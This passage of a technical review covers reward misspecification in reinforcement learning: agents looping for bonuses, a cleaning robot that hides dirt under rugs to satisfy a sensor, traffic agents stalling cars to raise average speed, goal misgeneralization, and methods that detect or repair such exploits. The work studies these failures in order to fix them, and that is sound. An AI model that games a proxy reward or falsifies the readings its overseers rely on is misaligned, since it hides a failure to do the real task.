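**The agent keeps returning to the same states.** A program can count the different states in a test episode and list the rewards the agent earns each time round a loop. The designer can then compare the value of looping for ever with the value of finishing. Once the agent has the key, finishing is worth 0.590. With a bonus of 0.15, looping is worth 0.711, so the reward is at fault and more training won't help. With a bonus of 0.05, looping is worth 0.237, so an agent that still loops has failed to learn the best behaviour for its reward, and the designer should look at the exploration, the network or the training time.

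**Episodes end early.** A falling average episode length can mean that the agent is succeeding faster or dying sooner. In the example grid, a success takes at least 10 steps, while the agent can reach the lava in two. The program should record why each episode ended and average the lengths separately for each outcome. Many deaths at the start of training are not alarming in themselves, but a death rate that rises as the agent takes fewer random actions suggests that the agent is learning to die.

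**One part of the reward dominates.** Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trace many cases of specification gaming to people misjudging how small rewards add up. To check whether one part dominates, the program has to log each part separately. Bonuses normally make up a large share of the return before the first success, when the agent can earn nothing else. Recalculating the returns of recorded episodes with one part halved is more informative. Halving the bonus from 0.15 to 0.075 lowers the loop's return from 0.576 to 0.288 and the direct route's from 0.497 to 0.442. The direct route then earns more than the loop, so the size of the bonus determines which behaviour is best. This calculation needs no new training, but it only covers behaviours that someone has recorded.

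### A cleaning robot that hid the dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a 25-square grid in which the training reward can look perfect while the robot cleans nothing. Four squares are dirty and one holds a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming a dirty square picks up one unit of dirt, which is all the robot can carry, and vacuuming at the bin empties the robot's load.

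A cheap sensor counts the squares that are either empty or covered. It reads 20 at the start, because it does not count the four dirty squares or the bin, and can reach 24. The robot earns the change in this count on each step. The task measure is the number of units it delivers to the bin:

| Event | Reward from the sensor | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Covering dirt | +1 | 0 |
| Picking up dirt | +1 | 0 |
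| Emptying dirt into the bin | 0 | +1 |

The delivery itself earns no reward. It helps the robot only by freeing it to pick up another unit, and covering the next unit is quicker.

Osei first compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, with 40 steps per episode. A policy that covered all the dirt averaged a sensor score of 24.0 and delivered nothing, while one that carried dirt to the bin scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. This test reveals the fault before any training, because the two policies get almost the same sensor score even though only one delivers dirt.

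Osei then trained a DQN agent on one fixed layout, with γ = 0.95 and a potential-based shaping reward for moving towards the dirt or the bin. After 500 episodes, its greedy policy reached a sensor score of 23. It had covered two units and delivered none.

To repair this, Osei defined a penalty of 1 for each unit covered, plus 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt on the last step. The program subtracted twice this penalty from the training reward, so covering a unit earned 1 − 2 = −1. The repaired agent also reached a sensor score of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units.

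### Why the cost equals the gap

Osei chose the cost so that, over any episode,

proxy = true + cost

Here "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor count, and "true" is the number of deliveries. The proof follows each unit of dirt to the end of the episode:

| What happened to the unit | Proxy | True | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never touched it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The robot covered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
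| The robot delivered it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot was still carrying it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The equation holds in every row, and each unit belongs to exactly one row, so the equation also holds for the sum. Osei's own proof leaves out untouched dirt, but this doesn't affect the result because untouched dirt adds nothing to either side.

If a program prevents the cost from exceeding a limit K, the robot must make at least proxy − K deliveries. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train an agent with such a limit. In this grid, deleting the cover action keeps the cost at 1 or below, because the robot can carry only one unit. A robot that then raises the sensor count by three must have delivered at least two units. The guarantee does not ensure that the robot delivers anything, because a robot that stands still satisfies it with a proxy of 0 and no deliveries.

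The equation also weakens Osei's claim that the agent learns without access to the true reward. A program that can measure both the sensor count and the cost can subtract the cost from the count to get the number of deliveries. With a penalty of 2, the undiscounted reward before shaping is proxy − 2 × cost, which equals deliveries minus cost. The robot therefore receives the task measure in another form, with the rewards on different steps.

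### How much the penalty achieved

The published numbers can't all come from the same episode. A final score of 23 means that the sensor count rose by three, but Osei's check of the equation for the unrepaired agent uses a rise of two. If the agent covered two units and scored 23, it must also have picked up a third and kept it. The cost should then be three, and the equation would still hold, as 3 = 0 + 3.

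The repaired agent's figures are 3 = 2 + 1. It covered nothing, so the cost of 1 means it was still carrying a unit at the end. Osei nevertheless describes the final policy as free of abandonment.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations by the honest hand-written policy. In an earlier version of the method, Osei stored the demonstrations in the ordinary replay buffer. Once new experience overwrote them, deliveries fell back towards the unrepaired agent's level. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. A fair test would train four groups of agents for the same number of episodes, with the penalty, the demonstrations, both, or neither, using several seeds and layouts.

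Discounting weakens the penalty for abandoned dirt. If the robot picks up a unit with 35 steps left, a penalty of 2 on the last step is discounted to 2 × 0.95³⁵ ≈ 0.33, less than the 1 it earns for the pickup. With 14 or more steps left, picking up dirt and never delivering it is still better than ignoring it. Delivering it is better still, but the incentive is small. The network also receives no step count, so it must assign the same Q-values whether a robot carrying dirt is in mid-episode or about to incur the penalty.

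The largest limitation is that Osei knew which behaviours to penalise. If the robot had found a third way to satisfy the sensor, such as parking on top of dirt to hide it, the penalty would not have covered that behaviour and the equation would have failed.

### Exploits that only stronger agents find

A reward can pass every check and fail later, when someone trains a larger network or gives the agent more time. In the example grid, a one-time bonus of 0.6 in the room that locks behind the agent makes entering that room better than going to the goal. An agent that never discovers the room reaches the goal every time, but one that explores better finds the room and stops reaching the goal.

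Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of this effect in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations and trained agents with networks of different sizes. They used PPO for traffic control and pandemic policy, SAC for insulin dosing, and IMPALA, which also learns a policy directly, for an Atari game. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks led to worse results on the task measure, and in four of those five the decline was sudden.

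In one traffic simulation, the aim was to keep commutes short, but the agent received a reward for high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge a self-driving car onto a motorway, but agents with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. The average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car could not finish their commute.

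The researchers also varied the agents' abilities in other ways. Longer training on the Atari game first improved the task measure and then made it worse. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the traffic reward about the same but worsened the task measure. Greater ability was not always harmful, though, because larger networks both flew better and scored more points when the Atari reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible.

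A high correlation between the training reward and the task measure did not prevent these failures. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most of the cases they tested, including some where agents exploited the reward. The correlation describes an agent's current behaviour, and it was usually higher early in training than at the end. A designer who measures it with a half-trained agent may therefore be overconfident.

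The researchers tested detectors that flag bad agents by comparing each agent's choices with those of a trusted smaller agent. On five tasks with 10 to 23 agents each, they measured how often a detector rated a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing gives 50%. The best detector for each task scored between 71% and 89%, but every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a designer would not know in advance which one to trust.

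### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a method that, unlike Osei's penalty, does not require a person to name the exploit. The person only says which of two episodes is better, one from the current agent and the other from a reference policy, such as a simple set of rules. From these comparisons, a neural network learns a correction that the program adds to the original reward, and the agent trains again.

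Many corrections to the reward could explain the same choice between two episodes, so the method favours leaving the reward unchanged where it already ranks them correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the worse episode's reward over raising the better one's.

In the example grid with a bonus of 0.15 per pickup, a person would prefer the direct route to the endless loop. Both include picking up the key, but only the loop includes dropping it. A correction that penalises the drop can therefore fix the ranking without affecting the direct route. A penalty of about 0.023 is enough to make finishing the best behaviour again.

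The researchers tested the method on four tasks, three of them based on the simulations of Pan and colleagues. The fourth was a grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* in which the agent must water tomatoes but can step onto a square that makes every tomato look watered. As in Osei's grid, the reward depends on a reading that the agent can falsify. With three seeds per setting, agents trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy on all four tasks. The method usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

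A program made these comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, so the results don't show how well people would do. A person watching recordings may miss an exploit that looks like ordinary behaviour. The repair also did not always last. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

### Keys that the agent did not need

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing when its reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in mazes with keys and locked chests. The agents received a reward for opening a chest, which used up one key, but not for collecting keys.

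The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes they even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed what the agents were carrying.

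This differs from specification gaming because the agents earned less reward than they could have. There was no bonus for collecting keys, so the designer can't fix the behaviour by removing one. Nothing in the training mazes distinguished "collect every key" from "collect the keys you need". The researchers suggest that agents may learn the first rule because keys are easier to get than opened chests.

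An agent in the example grid could acquire the same habit, since the door is always locked in training. A designer can test for it by leaving the door open and seeing whether the agent still fetches the key. The designer could also add a spare key as a second test. Neither test requires changing the reward, but the designer has to think of each variation in advance.

The usual remedy is to make training more varied. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin normally lies at the far right of the level. The trained agents ran to the right and mostly ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

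The share of corrective training levels needed varies, and 2% is not always enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the keys-and-chests task as a grid world and again used PPO. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a varying share had 10 keys and 3 chests. Agents kept collecting too many keys until the levels with more keys than chests made up about 10% of training. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, placing the cheese elsewhere in 1% of levels was enough.

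Rare levels hardly affect the average return. If returns run from 0 to 1 and only 1% of levels expose the unintended behaviour, an agent that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Ordinary training may never remove such a small shortfall.

The researchers therefore tested methods that train more often on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. Given the best possible return, the most flexible method prevented the unintended behaviour even when only one level in 100,000 exposed it. Otherwise, the method has to estimate regret using the best return the agent has achieved so far. If a level offers three chests and the agent only ever opens one, the estimated regret is 0 but the true regret is 2. With this estimate, the same method did worse in keys and chests than choosing levels at random.

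### Habits left over from earlier training

Designers sometimes train an agent with a bonus and then remove it, expecting the agent to forget it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to test this expectation. They trained PPO agents in mazes for 3 million steps to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, and then trained most of them for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing one pair in each maze and recording which object the agent reached first.

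The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for shapes and colours that no longer earned a reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on it more and learned less about what was new in the second goal.

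These experiments changed the goal instead of removing a shaping reward, so they don't measure how long a key bonus would keep influencing an agent after it was removed. They do give a reason to repeat the open-door test after removing the bonus.

It is also difficult to guess which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. In an earlier experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze. When these agents had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they followed colour over shape and chose the gem 89% of the time.

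### Learning how much an added reward should count

Instead of adjusting a bonus by hand after each failure, a designer can let a program learn its weight. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, do this with two nested training processes. The inner one trains an agent on a mixture of rewards:

learned term + weight₁ × task reward + weight₂ × added reward

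The outer process measures the trained agent only by its task reward, and adjusts the learned term and both weights to improve that result. The weights can differ between states, so the process can keep a bonus in one state and cancel it in another. It also favours mixtures that work with a low discount factor, because an agent can learn more easily when good actions earn their reward quickly.

In one test grid, reaching the goal earned 100 and each visit to the centre square earned a bonus of 50. With a discount factor above about 0.78, an agent on the centre square gains more by stepping off and back on forever than by taking any route to the goal. The program learned a weight that turned the bonus into a penalty, and the agent stopped circling there.

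The researchers then compared their method with simply adding the two rewards, and with an attempt to turn the added reward into a potential. The inner algorithm in their method was REINFORCE, an older relative of PPO that updates the policy from whole episodes. In Cart Pole, where a perfect score is 500, the added reward favoured either good or bad actions. In Mountain Car, where reaching the top is worth 1, it favoured either good actions or high speed:

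| Task and added reward | Learned weights | Simple sum | Attempted potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole, good actions | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Cart Pole, bad actions | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, good actions | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Learning how much weight to give the added reward prevented a near-total failure in Cart Pole when that reward was bad, but was no better than simply adding it to the original reward when it was good.

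The last column is not a fair test of potential-based shaping in Cart Pole, because the added reward there depended on the action as well as the state. A potential that depends on the action shifts each action's Q-value by a different amount, so it can change how the actions rank. A high potential lowers an action's Q-value, whether the action is good or bad. This would explain why the bad advice led to a better score (500) than the good advice (9).

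Gupta and colleagues also prove that a proper potential doesn't change REINFORCE's average update, so it gives the agent no extra guidance on average. It can, however, make individual updates noisier. The proof relies on returns from whole episodes, so it doesn't cover every version of PPO, and it doesn't apply to DQN.

Learning the weights works only if the agent sometimes earns the task reward. If a bad bonus keeps every agent away from the goal, the outer process has no basis for choosing between weights. The method also needs more computation than a single training run, and the published tests did not use DQN.

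Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the case where the program never receives the true reward. They assume only that it has a known correlation r with the designer's reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. Their method then trains a PPO agent against the worst true reward that fits this assumption. Compared with the reference policy, the agent's improvement in true reward is at least

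rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

P is the gain in the designer's reward, measured in standard deviations. D measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from that of the reference policy, and is 0 if the two are the same. With r = 0.7 and P = 1, the guaranteed improvement is 0.19 when D = 1.5 but −0.73 when D = 5. The same gain in the designer's reward is therefore much less trustworthy if the agent earned it by behaving very differently from the reference policy.

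One version of the method treats the reward as a weighted sum of known parts, such as speed and acceleration in traffic, and finds the weights that would make the current agent score worst. The designer can use these weights to see which part of the reward the agent is most likely to be exploiting. In traffic and pandemic simulations, agents trained with the method did better under worst-case rewards than agents trained with an earlier method that penalised unfamiliar behaviour. The version with known parts lost some of its advantage when the true reward included a part the designer had left out. The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do so.
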